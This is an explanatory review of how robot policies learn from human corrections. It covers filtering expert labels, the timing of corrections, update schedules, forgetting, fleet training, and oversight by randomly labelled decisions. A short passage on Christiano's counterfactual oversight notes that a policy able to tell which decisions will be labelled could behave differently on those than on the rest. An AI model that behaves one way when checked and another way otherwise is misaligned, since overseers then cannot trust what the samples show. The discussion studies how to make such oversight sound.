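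Corrections can also differ from demonstrations in speed. Larchenko's episodes with corrections lasted about twice as long as the organisers' demonstrations. The policy predicts how far each joint should move per time step, so training on both sources unchanged would teach it different step sizes for the same situation. Larchenko resampled the corrections to double their speed before training.

A robot can also learn the habits of whoever corrects it. Allshire and colleagues showed this with demonstrations of T-shirt folding, by adding the operator's identity to the written instruction during training. They then ran the same policy with the identity of an operator who averaged 59 seconds per shirt, and again with that of an operator who averaged 205 seconds and folded less neatly. The policy finished 8 of 10 shirts with the first identity and 5 of 10 with the second, with poorer folds. Labelling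 the data by operator lets the robot learn from everyone's data and still imitate the better operator. A policy trained only on that operator's recordings finished just 2 of 10 shirts.

A policy can also go wrong by relying on the robot's own recent actions, like the car that keeps braking because it was already braking. The ABC policies receive the last few executed actions as an input, which makes their motion smoother. In one example, the gripper missed a bottle, but the policy still moved it towards the bin as if it held the bottle. When the same policy planned without the recent actions, it responded to the missed grasp. In T-shirt folding, shortening this input from four actions to one raised the number of finished shirts from 5 to 8 out of 10.

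This matters for corrections because the team uses the same input when an operator hands control back to the policy. The operator's last few actions steer the policy towards what should come next, such as another attempt at a flap instead of the next fold. That makes the handover smoother, but it relies on the policy continuing whatever it was just doing.

### Labels from an expert who sees more than the robot

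An expert's label can be correct but useless to the policy if it depends on information the policy can't observe. Lee, Ying and Zhao (2026) encountered this problem in *VLX-Go*, with a simulated robot that follows a person described in words. Their expert was a program that knew the true positions of the robot and everyone in the scene, but the policy had only the description and about three seconds of camera images.

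The team used DAgger and let the policy do all the driving. Whenever the policy lost sight of the person, the expert still labelled the images with commands to pursue the person, who was not in view. The policy learned from these labels to accelerate without seeing anyone, and collisions rose sharply.

This is predictable because VLX-Go trains by squared error, and for a given set of images the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of the labels. Suppose that people who vanish behind a pillar go left half of the time and right half of the time. The expert's labels are "forward and left" and "forward and right" in equal numbers. Their average is to drive straight towards the pillar at nearly full speed, an action the expert never recommended. More labels of the same kind only bring the policy's prediction closer to this average.

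Lee, Ying and Zhao therefore kept a label only if it met at least one of these conditions:

- The person was within the required following distance and well framed in the image.
- The robot was closer than 1.2 metres to the person. Here the expert backs away, which is useful to learn.
- The policy had kept the person in frame for at least a second and then lost them. The labels count until the person is back in frame, for two seconds at most.

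The time limit in the third rule fits the policy's memory. Two seconds after the robot loses sight of the person, the person still appears in the older images, so the policy has some evidence of where to turn.

For the final training run, the team mixed 20% filtered labels with 80% expert demonstrations. They evaluated the policy before and after on 1,405 simulated episodes per task:

| Task | Success before | Success after | Collisions before | Collisions after |
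|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following one person among others | 55.80% | 58.22% | 170 | 142 |
| Following one of several similar-looking people | 60.64% | 60.93% | 132 | 146 |

The gains were modest and collisions increased on the second task, so filtering made the labels usable but not safe in general. Some of the differences may be noise. When the team evaluated one model twice, about 23% of the episodes changed outcome. If those changes were independent and equally likely in both directions, the number of successes would typically shift by about 18 between runs. Successes rose by 34 on the first task, nearly twice that amount, but by only 4 on the second. The team did not measure how much each of the three rules contributed.

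An expert that sees more than the robot can still give helpful labels, as the expert in Boyalakuntla and colleagues' work did. Such labels mislead when nothing in the policy's input, including its memory, indicates which action the expert will choose. A human operator can cause the same problem by standing beside the robot and looking around an obstacle that blocks its camera. An operator who works only from the robot's camera images avoids this problem.

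### Recovering when nothing is wrong

After the failure prefix is cut from a recording, the repair that remains can also teach the wrong behaviour. When a plug jams, for example, the right action is to pull it back and line it up again. A policy trained on many such recordings may pull back in states that look similar but need no repair. It still completes the task, but with unnecessary movements.

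*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by comparing late with early corrections. For late corrections, the operator watched the robot and took over when an error occurred or seemed likely. For early corrections, the operator wore a headset that showed the next 1.5 seconds of the policy's planned motion over the real scene, and took over before the robot carried out a bad plan. The operator gave five episodes of each kind for every combination of task and amount of starting data. The tasks were picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot on a stove and putting a lemon in a drawer.

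The team then counted recovery movements made when there was no error to recover from, using 120 successful runs for each kind of training. Policies trained on late corrections made 214 such movements, and those trained on early corrections made 21. The two datasets contained similar proportions of correction frames, so the amount of correction data does not explain the gap. For policies trained on late corrections, the count also fell on every task as the team added demonstrations. On the lemon task, the count over ten runs fell from 24 to 18 to 10 as the share of correction frames dropped from 23% to 6%.

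Fewer wasted movements did not reliably mean more completed tasks. The next table gives the average success rate over the four tasks with the fewest starting demonstrations, from 25 runs per task. The average was 16% before any corrections.

| Training method | Late corrections | Early corrections | Two early and three late episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on the corrections | 37% | 40% | 52% |
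| Preference training | 31% | 54% | 12% |

With behaviour cloning, early corrections did better than late ones on two tasks, worse on towel folding and equally well on the banana task. A mixture of the two did best on all four. A likely reason is that early corrections show the direct way to do the task, while late ones show how to recover from mistakes, and a policy that still makes mistakes needs both. If the operator prevents every mistake, the policy gets no examples of recovery.

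Preference training also uses the plans that the operator rejected. While the operator is in control, the policy goes on producing plans without carrying them out. The software pairs each rejected plan A⁻ with the motion A⁺ that the robot actually made from the same state, and training reduces

L = −log σ(β[ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)])

Here ℓ is the policy's ordinary imitation loss on a motion, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply L contrasts the two motions. L falls as the policy fits the correction better than its own rejected plan. Training also includes the ordinary loss on the original demonstrations.

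With early corrections, this raised average success from 40% to 54%, using the same recordings as behaviour cloning. With the mixed episodes, it produced 12%, which is below the policy's level before any corrections. The cause is unclear, and Jiang and colleagues conclude only that the value of mixing depends on the training method. Each result also rests on a single set of five correction episodes per task, so the figures could change with another operator or session. Even so, the reversal shows that the best dataset for one training method can greatly reduce success with another, so a team should test the data again before changing the method.

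### Whole rollouts or corrections only?

Corrections can also work very well. The clearest recent case is *Pixel-UMI*, in which Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed mobile robot to fold a cardboard box and to put a jacket on a hanger. The first policy was trained on 393 human demonstrations of the box task and 261 of the jacket task, recorded with hand-held grippers and a headset, without a robot. An operator then corrected the policy as it ran, until the team had 60 successful corrected rollouts per task. The team retrained from scratch on all the data, collected another 60 rollouts per task with the new policy, and retrained again.

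They measured task progress, which gives partial credit for completed stages, in 20 trials per condition:

| Robot data added to the human demonstrations | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corrected rollouts | 6.82% | 50.68% | 79.77% |
| Interventions only | 6.82% | 47.27% | 69.77% |

Each round of corrections let the policy reach later stages of the task, so the next round could address failures that it hadn't previously got far enough to make. The version that kept whole rollouts did slightly better than the other after the first round and ten points better after the second. Both versions used the same recordings and differed only in what the team kept from them.

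Part of the large initial gain probably came from the corrected rollouts being the policy's first examples of real robot commands, rather than from the corrections as such. The hand-held grippers record where the hands went but not the commands or forces a robot would need to do the same. When a robot presses a cardboard tab into its slot, for example, the commanded position may lie beyond the surface, which the recorded motion cannot show. Liu and colleagues did not compare the corrected rollouts with an equal number of ordinary robot demonstrations, which they say are often hard to collect for these tasks without a partly trained policy to help.

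The same gap helps explain why training on whole rollouts worked better. The stretches under the policy's control pair the robot's own camera views with commands that worked. A policy trained only on the 120 whole rollouts per task reached 73.41%, compared with 69.77% for one trained on human demonstrations and interventions together.

These whole rollouts included the seconds before each takeover. Including those seconds ruined towel folding in Liufu and colleagues' experiment, but the recordings differ in ways that could explain this. Liufu and colleagues' operators made errors on purpose, so the footage before each repair showed deliberate mistakes. In Pixel-UMI the policy was attempting the task, and much of what it did before a takeover was probably sound. Liufu and colleagues also started with 200 robot demonstrations with correct commands, so the extra footage had less to add than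 in Pixel-UMI. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

The results suggest that keeping whole rollouts is better when the policy does most of the task well, the rollout ends in success, and the earlier demonstrations come from another body, camera or room. The stretches between takeovers then teach the policy what normal operation looks like in its current setting. The results also suggest that keeping only the corrections is safer when most of the footage before a takeover shows the mistake, and the demonstrations and corrections look alike. If they look different, as with the cage, the policy also needs some footage of normal operation in the new setting.

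Corrections also make up less of the collected data as the policy improves. At the ABC team's rates, an hour of collection contains about 18 minutes of corrections in the first round and 9 in the second. A policy trained only on corrections therefore gets less new data per hour, and a growing share of that data comes from unusual situations. Larchenko collected corrections mainly from the hardest starting positions and later suspected this was a mistake, because the garments in the final were mostly easier to fold than expected.

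Training on whole rollouts can also reinforce mistakes. Between takeovers, the policy trains on its own actions, so it cannot learn anything better from those stretches, and a slightly crooked fold that the operator let pass becomes an example to copy. Larchenko's low weight for such frames and the ABC team's fixed 10% share limit this effect while keeping some ordinary work in the data. Both methods require only a record of who was in control at each moment, which is easy to save during collection and hard to reconstruct afterwards.

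## Is it riskier to update during operation than between rounds?

Updating during operation can be riskier, but how often the policy changes seems to matter less than what each update trains on. The two robot experiments closest to the question gave different results. In one, a policy that learned from corrections in small batches failed every trial, while a policy that learned from the same number of corrections in a single batch succeeded every time. In the other, a robot that kept switching to newer versions of its policy during the session ended up performing about as well as one that was trained only after all the data had been collected.

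### What a short update cycle changes

Suppose the operators of the plug-inserting arm install a new policy after every five plugs instead of once a night. Each update then has only a few minutes of new data, probably from one operator and one tray of sockets. If the last five plugs all came in too far left, nearly all the new labels are corrections to the right, and a policy trained on them may start to miss to the right.

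How far this goes depends on how much earlier data the update includes. If a share r of the training samples comes from earlier data, training minimises

L(θ) = (1 − r) · L_new(θ) + r · L_old(θ)

where L_new and L_old are the average imitation losses on the new and the earlier data. With r = 0, the loss does not rise when the policy gets worse at something the new data doesn't show. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so adjusting them for one situation can spoil another, and this produces catastrophic forgetting. Retraining overnight on the whole dataset avoids most of it, because the old skills stay in the loss. A large model rarely has time for that during a session, so an in-session system has to make do with a sample of the old data, or with none.

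The person watching the robot also has less time to learn how each version behaves. Operators learn where a policy tends to fail and watch those moments closely, but an update can remove one failure and introduce another elsewhere. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) expected the timing of operators' interventions to change as the policy changes. Gu and colleagues' system switches to a new checkpoint every five successful episodes. In one task, 41 successful episodes took 21.6 minutes of robot motion, so each version averaged less than three minutes of successful operation before being replaced. If a version makes a certain mistake once in 20 episodes, an operator who watches five episodes has a 23% chance of seeing it.

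The dataset also accumulates episodes from policy versions that are no longer in use. An expert's label stays correct for its state, but the current policy may never reach that state again. Segments where the policy was in control lose more of their value over time, because they record the actions of an older and usually weaker version.

Old data is still worth keeping, and a trajectory's age is a poor guide to its value. Liu and colleagues limited storage to 500 trajectories in two simulated tasks, where the robot had collected more than 3,000 and more than 1,600. Discarding either the oldest or the newest trajectories first gave worse policies than keeping everything. Discarding those with the least human intervention gave policies at least as good as keeping everything, and training reached 90% success in half as many passes through the data.

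### Small batches that ruined a policy

In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied two tasks that depend on contact force. In one, a robot arm slid a fork-shaped tool under books lying flat on a shelf, tipped them up and pushed them against the shelf wall until they stood. In the other, it threaded a thin belt around two pulleys. A base policy trained on 150 demonstrations per task succeeded in 40% of the book trials and 20% of the belt trials.

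The team then collected 50 correction episodes in each of three ways. A person recorded new demonstrations from starting positions where the policy had failed, took over from the running policy, or held a handle on the arm and pushed while the policy kept running. With the handle, the person could feel the motion the policy was commanding and change it only as much as necessary. The team used each kind of data to update the policy in several ways, and tested each combination of data and update method in 20 trials per task.

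| Policy | Book flipping | Belt assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 40% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned on corrections alone, average of the three kinds | 10% | 5% |
| Retrained on all data, average of the three kinds | 38% | 25% |
| Add-on network with force sensing, handle corrections | 100% | 70% |

Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing network on new data, cut the success rate here by 30 percentage points on books and 15 on belts, even though the team froze the part of the network that processes images. The fine-tuned policies made noisy movements that soon took the robot into unfamiliar states. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the corrections and the original demonstrations. Retraining from scratch on both sets of data gave stable motion but barely changed the results, with one success fewer in 60 book trials and three more in 60 belt trials. The older data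 dominated, with 150 demonstrations to 50 correction episodes.

Each of these policies was updated only once, so frequent updating cannot have caused the damage from fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on new data alone is the quickest kind of update, which makes it tempting during a session.

The method that worked best leaves the base policy unchanged and trains a small second network, called a residual policy. The robot adds this network's output to the base policy's planned motion. The residual policy has about 2 MB of trainable weights and reuses the base policy's image processing. It issues commands 50 times a second, while the base policy plans once a second.

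Part of its success came from force sensing, which the base policy lacked. The best method without it reached 55% on books and 50% on belts. The team also tried two versions of the add-on, one of which received the base policy's planned action as an input, and reported the better one for each task. The worse version scored 75% on books and 25% on belts, so the belt result especially depended on this choice.

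To test the effect of update frequency, the team trained the add-on for book flipping in two ways, with the same amount of data and the same number of training passes:

- One add-on trained once, on 50 episodes of corrections to the base policy.
- The other trained on 20 episodes and then ran on the robot. The team updated it after every ten further episodes, three times in all.

The add-on trained once succeeded in every trial, while the one trained in small batches failed in every trial. As the updates went on, the operator had to make larger and larger corrections. The final policy always moved the tool in too high above the book. The base policy sometimes made the same mistake but succeeded 40% of the time, so the robot would have done better with the add-on switched off.

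Xu and colleagues link this result to catastrophic forgetting, which they describe as a known problem when DAgger fine-tunes a network on small batches of changing data. Forgetting would explain the collapse if each update trained mainly on the latest ten episodes. The growing corrections suggest another explanation. An add-on trained on 20 episodes has seen few states, and it may push the robot into states where neither it nor the base policy has useful training. The operator would then have to push harder, and the next version would learn larger movements from those pushes. Cheng and Boots constructed a similar worsening sequence, in which each policy creates the data that misleads the next. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

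Chance in the test trials cannot explain a gap between zero and 100%. But the comparison covers only one task and one reported training sequence per schedule, so it is unclear how often small batches would fail this badly.

In another experiment on the book task, the best policy came from training four times as often on the frames just after a correction began, which show when to react and in which direction. Success fell when the extra weight also covered the frames just before the correction. This agrees with the evidence from towel folding that training on the failure prefix is harmful.

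### Frequent updates that did no measurable harm

TIDE, a system by Gu and colleagues, updates even more often. Its pretrained policy has three billion parameters and predicts future video frames as well as actions. The team first trained the policy on demonstrations of the task, then continued training it on eight GPUs while it controlled two robot arms under supervision. The four tasks were inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, folding a towel, hanging a towel and packing a metal chain into a box.

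The robot installs a new checkpoint only between episodes, so the policy never changes during a motion, and every recorded episode comes from a single version. Each session took less than an hour from the first supervised episode to the final checkpoint.

One sixth of the training samples came from the original demonstrations and five sixths from the session so far. The session data included all earlier successful episodes, so the latest five episodes made up a shrinking share of it. In the bit task, people controlled the robot for 1,432 of the 38,839 recorded frames (3.69%), or about 48 seconds. The learner balanced human and policy actions within the session data so that the policy's own motion would not outweigh the human control.

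The policy also received a label showing whether a person or the policy had produced each action. Training used stretches of 50 consecutive actions, about 1.7 seconds, and left out any stretch that mixed the two sources. This reduced the weight of the moments just before a takeover. On the robot, the label was always set to "human" so that the policy would favour human behaviour. The principle is similar to that of the value labels Liufu and colleagues used, but this label records only who acted, not how good the action was.

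The most useful comparison was with a robot that ran the starting policy throughout. Operators corrected it for the same length of time, and the team then trained on the resulting data with the same mixture and number of training steps. Each final policy had 20 trials per task without human help. The two approaches completed the bit task equally often, while TIDE completed one more trial on each towel task and two more on chain packing, or four more in total out of 80. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Gu and colleagues call the performance comparable. Both approaches did better than further training on an equal amount of new demonstrations.

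Updating during the session thus did not clearly improve the final policy, but it did no measurable harm, and it let the robot use improvements before the session ended. The share of time under human control fell as the bit session went on, which may reflect a better policy, although the operator's habits could also have changed.

A test of the source labels on the bit task gave these results:

| Training data and labels | Average task progress |
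|---|---|
| Human and policy actions, with source labels | 80.0% |
| Human and policy actions, without source labels | 65.0% |
| Human actions only from the session | 67.5% |

The bit task has two stages, picking up the bit and inserting it, so 20 trials contain 40 stages. The three policies completed 32, 26 and 27 of them. The direction of the difference is plausible, but a gap of five or six stages on one task is weak evidence that the labels caused it.

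The comparison with the fixed policy also leaves out much of what matters in deployment. Gu and colleagues tested the final policies autonomously but report no such tests of the intermediate checkpoints, so one of them could have been worse than its predecessor while the operator made up for its errors. The training data included only episodes that ended in success, which excludes the most serious failures and may bias what the policy learns. All the tests used one robot platform and one base model. The team did not repeat the sessions, try other update schedules or check whether the policy kept its earlier skills over a longer period.

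### How much do robot policies forget?

Other experiments have measured forgetting directly by teaching a robot one task after another. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) did this on real arms with π0.5, a pretrained model with about 2.7 billion parameters. It used five one-arm tasks, such as stacking bowls and folding a towel, with 500 demonstrations each, and five two-arm tasks with 300 each. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completed steps.

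When training used only the current task's data, the policy lost most of what it had learned on earlier tasks. The first four one-arm tasks averaged 99 points right after the policy learned them, but 18 after it learned the fifth. For the first four two-arm tasks, the average fell from 93 to 25. The final averages across all five tasks were 31.4 for one-arm tasks and 38.3 for two-arm tasks.

Reusing a small set of earlier demonstrations in about one training step in five, a method called experience replay, prevented nearly all of this. Both groups then finished with an average of 97.2, better than the 82.6 and 83.2 from training on all five tasks at once for the same number of steps. Learning tasks in sequence is therefore not harmful as long as training continues to include the earlier ones.

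How often training used the old data had a large effect. The next table gives the average change in an earlier task's score between the time the policy learned it and the end of the sequence:

| Share of training steps that used old data | Average change in earlier scores |
|---|---|
| 5% | −21.1 |
| 10% | −8.75 |
| 20% | +1.5 |
| 50% | +8.68 |

At 50%, the policy kept its old skills best but learned new tasks less well. The amount of stored data mattered less. Storage equal to 2% of one task's demonstrations, about ten episodes in all for the one-arm tasks, was enough to keep the average change slightly above zero.

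But the 20% setting failed when Zhu and colleagues alternated between one-arm and two-arm tasks. Learning a one-arm task badly damaged the earlier two-arm skills. They had to raise the share to 30% and sample two-arm data twice as often as one-arm data. With these settings, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 2.7 points over ten tasks.

They also found that rescaling actions can do damage whatever the mixture. Training software usually rescales recorded actions to a standard range. Suppose the original demonstrations contain movements of up to 10 cm and a batch of corrections only movements of up to 2 cm. If an update recalculates the scale from the new batch, an output that used to mean 5 cm now means 1 cm. The team got the best results by setting the scale on the first task and never changing it. An in-session system faces the same problem whenever it rescales a new batch separately.

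Results in simulation are similar, and they show that forgetting also depends on the type of network. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares two large pretrained policies with smaller ones trained from scratch, on sequences of simulated tasks. With 2% of each task's dataset stored, success on earlier tasks fell by about 10 to 20 points for the large policies and 40 to 50 for the small ones. Without any old data, even the large policies lost between 56 and 76 points.

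Much of the lost skill was recoverable. When trained on a task's data again, one of the large models regained its earlier peak after 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small network needed 33% to 187%. Even if a large model can be retrained this quickly, a deployed robot will do the task badly until someone notices the loss and retrains it.

Zhu and colleagues argue that such simulations understate forgetting, because the tasks resemble one another and may overlap with the pretraining data. Both studies nevertheless agree that pretrained policies forget a great deal without old data but little with a modest amount of it.

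Both studies measured forgetting between tasks, whereas most in-session updates involve a single task. Correcting how a robot inserts a plug does not replace one skill with another, so the loss could be smaller than in those studies. It could also be harder to notice, for example if the robot gets better with one type of socket and worse with another that nobody has used that day.

### Why did one system fail and the other not?

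Update frequency alone cannot explain the opposite results. TIDE produced about eight checkpoints in the bit task, while the failed add-on trained only four times, with more episodes between updates. The two experiments differed in many other ways:

| | Add-on trained in small batches | TIDE |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A small network trained from scratch | Most of a large pretrained policy |
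| Original demonstrations in each update | None | One sixth of the samples |
| Human corrections | Pushes added to the policy's motion | Full takeovers |
| The policy's own motion | Counts as "no correction needed" | Kept as training data, with a source label |
| Task | Forceful contact with books | Insertion, towels and a chain |

The use of old data is the best-supported explanation. Zhu and colleagues' results show how much it can matter on real robots, and it is one of the remedies that follow from Cheng and Boots's stability condition. TIDE's share of original demonstrations, about 17%, is much lower than the 80% of earlier data in the ABC team's round-based mixture. But TIDE also keeps training on everything from the current session, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

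The network's small size and lack of pretraining probably contributed. The add-on was trained from scratch on 20 episodes, and the simulations suggest that such networks forget more. However, size and pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because the same network reached 100% when it trained once on 50 episodes.

How the two parts of the book-flipping policy interact may also have mattered. The base policy reacts to wherever the add-on has moved the robot, and the operator then corrects their combined motion. TIDE has a single policy, and a takeover replaces its motion completely. However, in the single-batch experiments of Xu and colleagues, add-ons trained on takeovers did 45 points worse on books and 30 points worse on belts than those trained on pushes, so takeovers are not generally the safer kind of data. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so the contribution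 of each is unknown.

### Rounds that overlap with operation

A robot can keep working while its next policy trains, without switching policies every few minutes. In Sirius, a 2022 system by Liu and colleagues, the robot runs the latest finished policy while the next one trains on all the data collected up to the start of the round, so the supervisor deals with only one version for the whole round.

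Sirius gave human interventions half of the training weight and ignored the 15 robot actions (about two seconds) before each one. Over three rounds, its policies improved on two simulated and two real tasks, and the share of human control fell. Each task had only one operator, so this drop may partly reflect that person getting used to the robot. The study did not compare updating in rounds with updating more often.

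Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), at the company Physical Intelligence, also work in rounds, but they do not train each version from the previous one. Their method, RECAP, described in *π*0.6*, returns to the same pretrained checkpoint every time and fine-tunes it on all the data collected for the task so far. They found that this helped to avoid drift over several rounds. RECAP discards each version's parameters, so a bad update affects the next version only through the data collected with it.

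RECAP goes beyond imitation by letting the policy learn from its own attempts as well. People mark each episode as a success or a failure, and a separate network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Each action is then labelled for the policy according to whether it improved on that prediction, with human corrections always counted as improvements. Amin and colleagues consider corrections alone insufficient, because taking over disrupts the robot's work and even expert operators cannot keep the quality of their corrections constant.

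Even these slow, large updates did not bring steady progress. In factory box assembly, each round added 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections. The number of boxes the robot completed per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice the starting number after the second. Its success rate rose in both rounds, so the first update seems to have made it slower but more reliable. Working in rounds does not prevent such a setback, but it gives engineers time to find it before installing the policy.

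### Updating a whole fleet

In *Learning while Deploying*, the largest of these in-session experiments, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking shop shelves, brewing tea and packing shoes. The robots shared one policy. A central computer trained it on their combined experience and sent out a new version every 50 training steps. A four-hour session produced about 60 hours of robot data, so the updates drew on far more varied experience than one robot could supply.

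Several parts of the design limit how much the policy can change. Every session mixes new data with stored demonstrations and earlier attempts. During the session, only the part of the policy that generates actions changes, while the part that processes images and language stays frozen. Training also pulls the policy towards the version that learned from demonstrations before any reward-based training, and this reference stays the same as new checkpoints arrive.

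Like RECAP, the system uses reward as well as human corrections. Reward helps with data from earlier versions of the policy, because a learned estimate of each action's value can separate their good actions from their bad ones, while plain imitation would copy both. The estimate can be wrong, though. Wang and colleagues found that estimating value over long stretches of an episode was less effective during live training, possibly because those stretches mixed the policy's actions with human ones.

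| Method | Average over eight tasks | Average over the four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Learning while Deploying, before the live session | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Learning while Deploying, after the live session | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The rise from 0.88 to 0.95 shows that a policy can improve while new versions reach many robots. The team did not compare live updates with collecting the same 60 hours under a fixed policy and training afterwards, so the result does not show which is better. RECAP scored lower, but it also uses a different learning method.

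Human-gated DAgger, the method closest to pure imitation in this comparison, improved the average but scored 0.60 on tea brewing, against 0.64 for the policy trained only on demonstrations. Wang and colleagues suspect that inconsistent human corrections hurt its performance on the long tasks. The 0.04 drop on tea brewing may also be noise.

Fleets are still growing, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes shared updates during deployment with up to 96 robots and no additional action labels from experts. A fleet reduces the problem of small, one-sided batches, but a faulty checkpoint can reach every robot at about the same time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple update schedule may not suit larger fleets or longer use, and that their learning method does not explicitly model safety. During their sessions, an operator could still take over after judging that a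 robot needed correcting.

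## What does labelling a random sample of decisions guarantee?

If an expert labels a random sample of a robot's decisions, the sample shows how often the policy goes wrong in ordinary operation, and training on it can keep the average loss low. But sampling does not limit how many times a rare failure happens before the expert labels an instance of it. Sampling takes less human effort than takeover, which requires a person to watch the robot all the time. Sampled decisions can wait until somebody has time to label them, and one person can label for many robots.

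### The human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this kind of supervision for autonomous systems in general. *Human in counterfactual loop* discusses systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or fight wars, and that act faster than people can check. For every decision, the procedure is:

1. The system flips a biased coin, which comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%.
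2. If it comes up heads, the system consults a human, who studies the case and gives feedback, possibly long after the action.
3. Whatever the coin shows, the system predicts what the human would say if consulted, and acts on that prediction.
4. The system learns from the feedback to make better predictions.

The loop is counterfactual because the system usually acts on the instruction it expects a human would have given if asked.

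For an arm that makes 30 decisions a second, a label rate of 0.001% means about one label an hour, and a rate of 1% means 18 a minute. Christiano gives two reasons for keeping the rate above zero: people forget how to do the job if the system never consults them, and the system needs some labels to learn what people want. A system that already predicts what people want well may need very few labels, just as someone who has heard a colleague ask for care with some boxes can guess how the colleague would react to a plan that involves dropping them.

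### Why the sample should match operation

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano puts the coin flip after the system's decision and argues that training and operating data then cannot noticeably differ. If the system does well on the labelled decisions, it must also be doing well on the rest. Suppose every decision has the same probability p of receiving a label, and P(s) is how often the robot meets state s. Then the share of s among the labelled states is

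P(s | labelled) = p · P(s) / p = P(s)

The label rate cancels out, so the labelled states are no harder or easier than the robot's ordinary work. Larchenko's corrections came mainly from the hardest starting positions, so they lacked this property.

The argument depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail in a robot's ordinary operation. One is that every decision can be sampled. If the recording software drops frames during fast motion or stops recording at an emergency stop, the sample misses some of the most important failures.

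The guarantee also requires that the policy cannot tell which decisions will get a label. Otherwise it could learn one behaviour for labelled cases and another for the rest, even without planning to. Larchenko's folding policy responded to a difference in image resizing that people could hardly see, so a system that compresses only the labelled frames could accidentally reveal which ones they are. Labelling every hundredth frame is also risky if the task repeats at a similar rhythm, because the labels may always fall on the same part of the motion. Christiano doubts that anyone will need a cryptographic random number generator to prevent such problems.

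The sample must also come from the period in question. Labels collected this week cover only the sockets and lighting the robot encountered this week, so labelling and training have to continue for as long as the robot works.

Finally, the comparison must use the action the policy chose before it trained on the label. A large network can memorise its training data, so a low error after training is weak evidence of a low error rate in operation. If 20 of 1,000 randomly sampled actions were wrong when the robot took them, the error rate in operation was probably between about 1% and 3%, provided the labels are correct and the sampled decisions are reasonably independent.

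Allshire and colleagues used a white cage for demonstrations but not for corrections. Labelling a random sample would have helped, because labelled and unlabelled frames would show the same room and the policy could not tell them apart by the background. But the older demonstrations would still show the cage and could still mislead the policy. Christiano expects this degree of care to be excessive in most applications, where engineers can more easily fix problems as they appear. He values the scheme mainly as a check that a robust and fairly efficient solution exists for extreme cases.

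Wei Dai (2019) restated the idea in machine-learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, and a counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody would read the answer. Dai describes the training as supervised, online and based on randomly selected episodes, with labels that do not depend on the system's output. The last condition prevents self-confirming predictions, such as when an oracle predicts that a share price will fall and investors who trust it sell, making the price fall.

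Robots have a version of this problem. A labeller who sees the action the robot chose, or a video of what followed, may approve the action because the plug went in. The labelling software should therefore show the state and hide the action. An oracle's answer can stay hidden for a whole training episode, but a robot has already moved by the time a coin flip determines whether its decision will be labelled. The label can still be independent of the current action, though the state depends on the robot's earlier actions.

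Dai also warns that a system built with current techniques could perform very badly while it adjusts to new conditions.

*Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) gives a formal result for a related problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of n actions and uses independent coin flips to decide when to ask which action is best. If the learner gets no feedback in the other rounds, its total regret is at most of the order of log n / p², where p is the label rate. At a label rate of 1% with log n = 10, the bound is about 100,000, or 1% of the largest possible loss over ten million decisions. Halving the label rate quadruples the bound.

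The bound holds for any sequence of losses that doesn't depend on what the learner does. A robot can break this condition because its actions change which states it meets next. The learner in this model also requests a label before it acts, so it makes no mistakes in the rounds when it does so.

### One random label per run

A method called STAGGER brings random labelling to robots whose actions affect their future states. It comes from *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, a later paper by the same Li and Zhang who constructed tasks in which online learners fail. STAGGER repeats four steps:

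1. The robot carries out one run with the current policy.
2. The software picks one state from that run, with every step equally likely.
3. The expert gives the right action for that state.
4. The learner updates the policy immediately, and the next run begins.

After N labels there are N policies. The final controller draws one of them at random before each run and uses it throughout. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected loss compared with the expert is at most

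u · H · (log B + 2 log(1/δ)) / N

The symbols have these meanings:

- u is the recovery cost, as in DAgger's bound.
- H is the number of steps in a run, written T in the earlier bounds.
- B is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and log is the natural logarithm.
- δ is the largest allowed chance that the bound fails.
- N is the number of labels, which equals the number of runs.

For u = 1, H = 1,000, log B = 10, δ = 0.05 and N = 10,000, the bound is 1,000 × (10 + 6) / 10,000, or about 1.6. If each step can lose at most 1, this is 1.6 out of a possible 1,000.

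The proof assumes that one of the B policies matches the expert exactly. The learner starts by giving all B policies equal weight and acts on their weighted mixture. Each label reduces the weight of the policies that gave the expert's action a low probability. The matching policy never loses weight because it always gives the expert's action probability 1, and this keeps the learner's total logarithmic loss over all rounds to at most log B.

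Each labelled state is a random draw from its run, so this also limits how often the policies disagree with the expert in states that nobody labelled. The fraction of steps on which each policy disagrees with the expert, summed over all rounds, is at most log B + 2 log(1/δ), or about 16 in the example. Averaged over 10,000 policies, that is at most about 0.16% of steps, or 1.6 mistakes in a run of 1,000 steps, each with a loss of at most 1.

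The robot used each of those policies once while it was learning, so the same calculation limits its expected loss during learning to about 16,000 over 10,000 runs. That loss could be spread evenly, at 1.6 per run, or concentrated in 16 runs that fail completely at every step.

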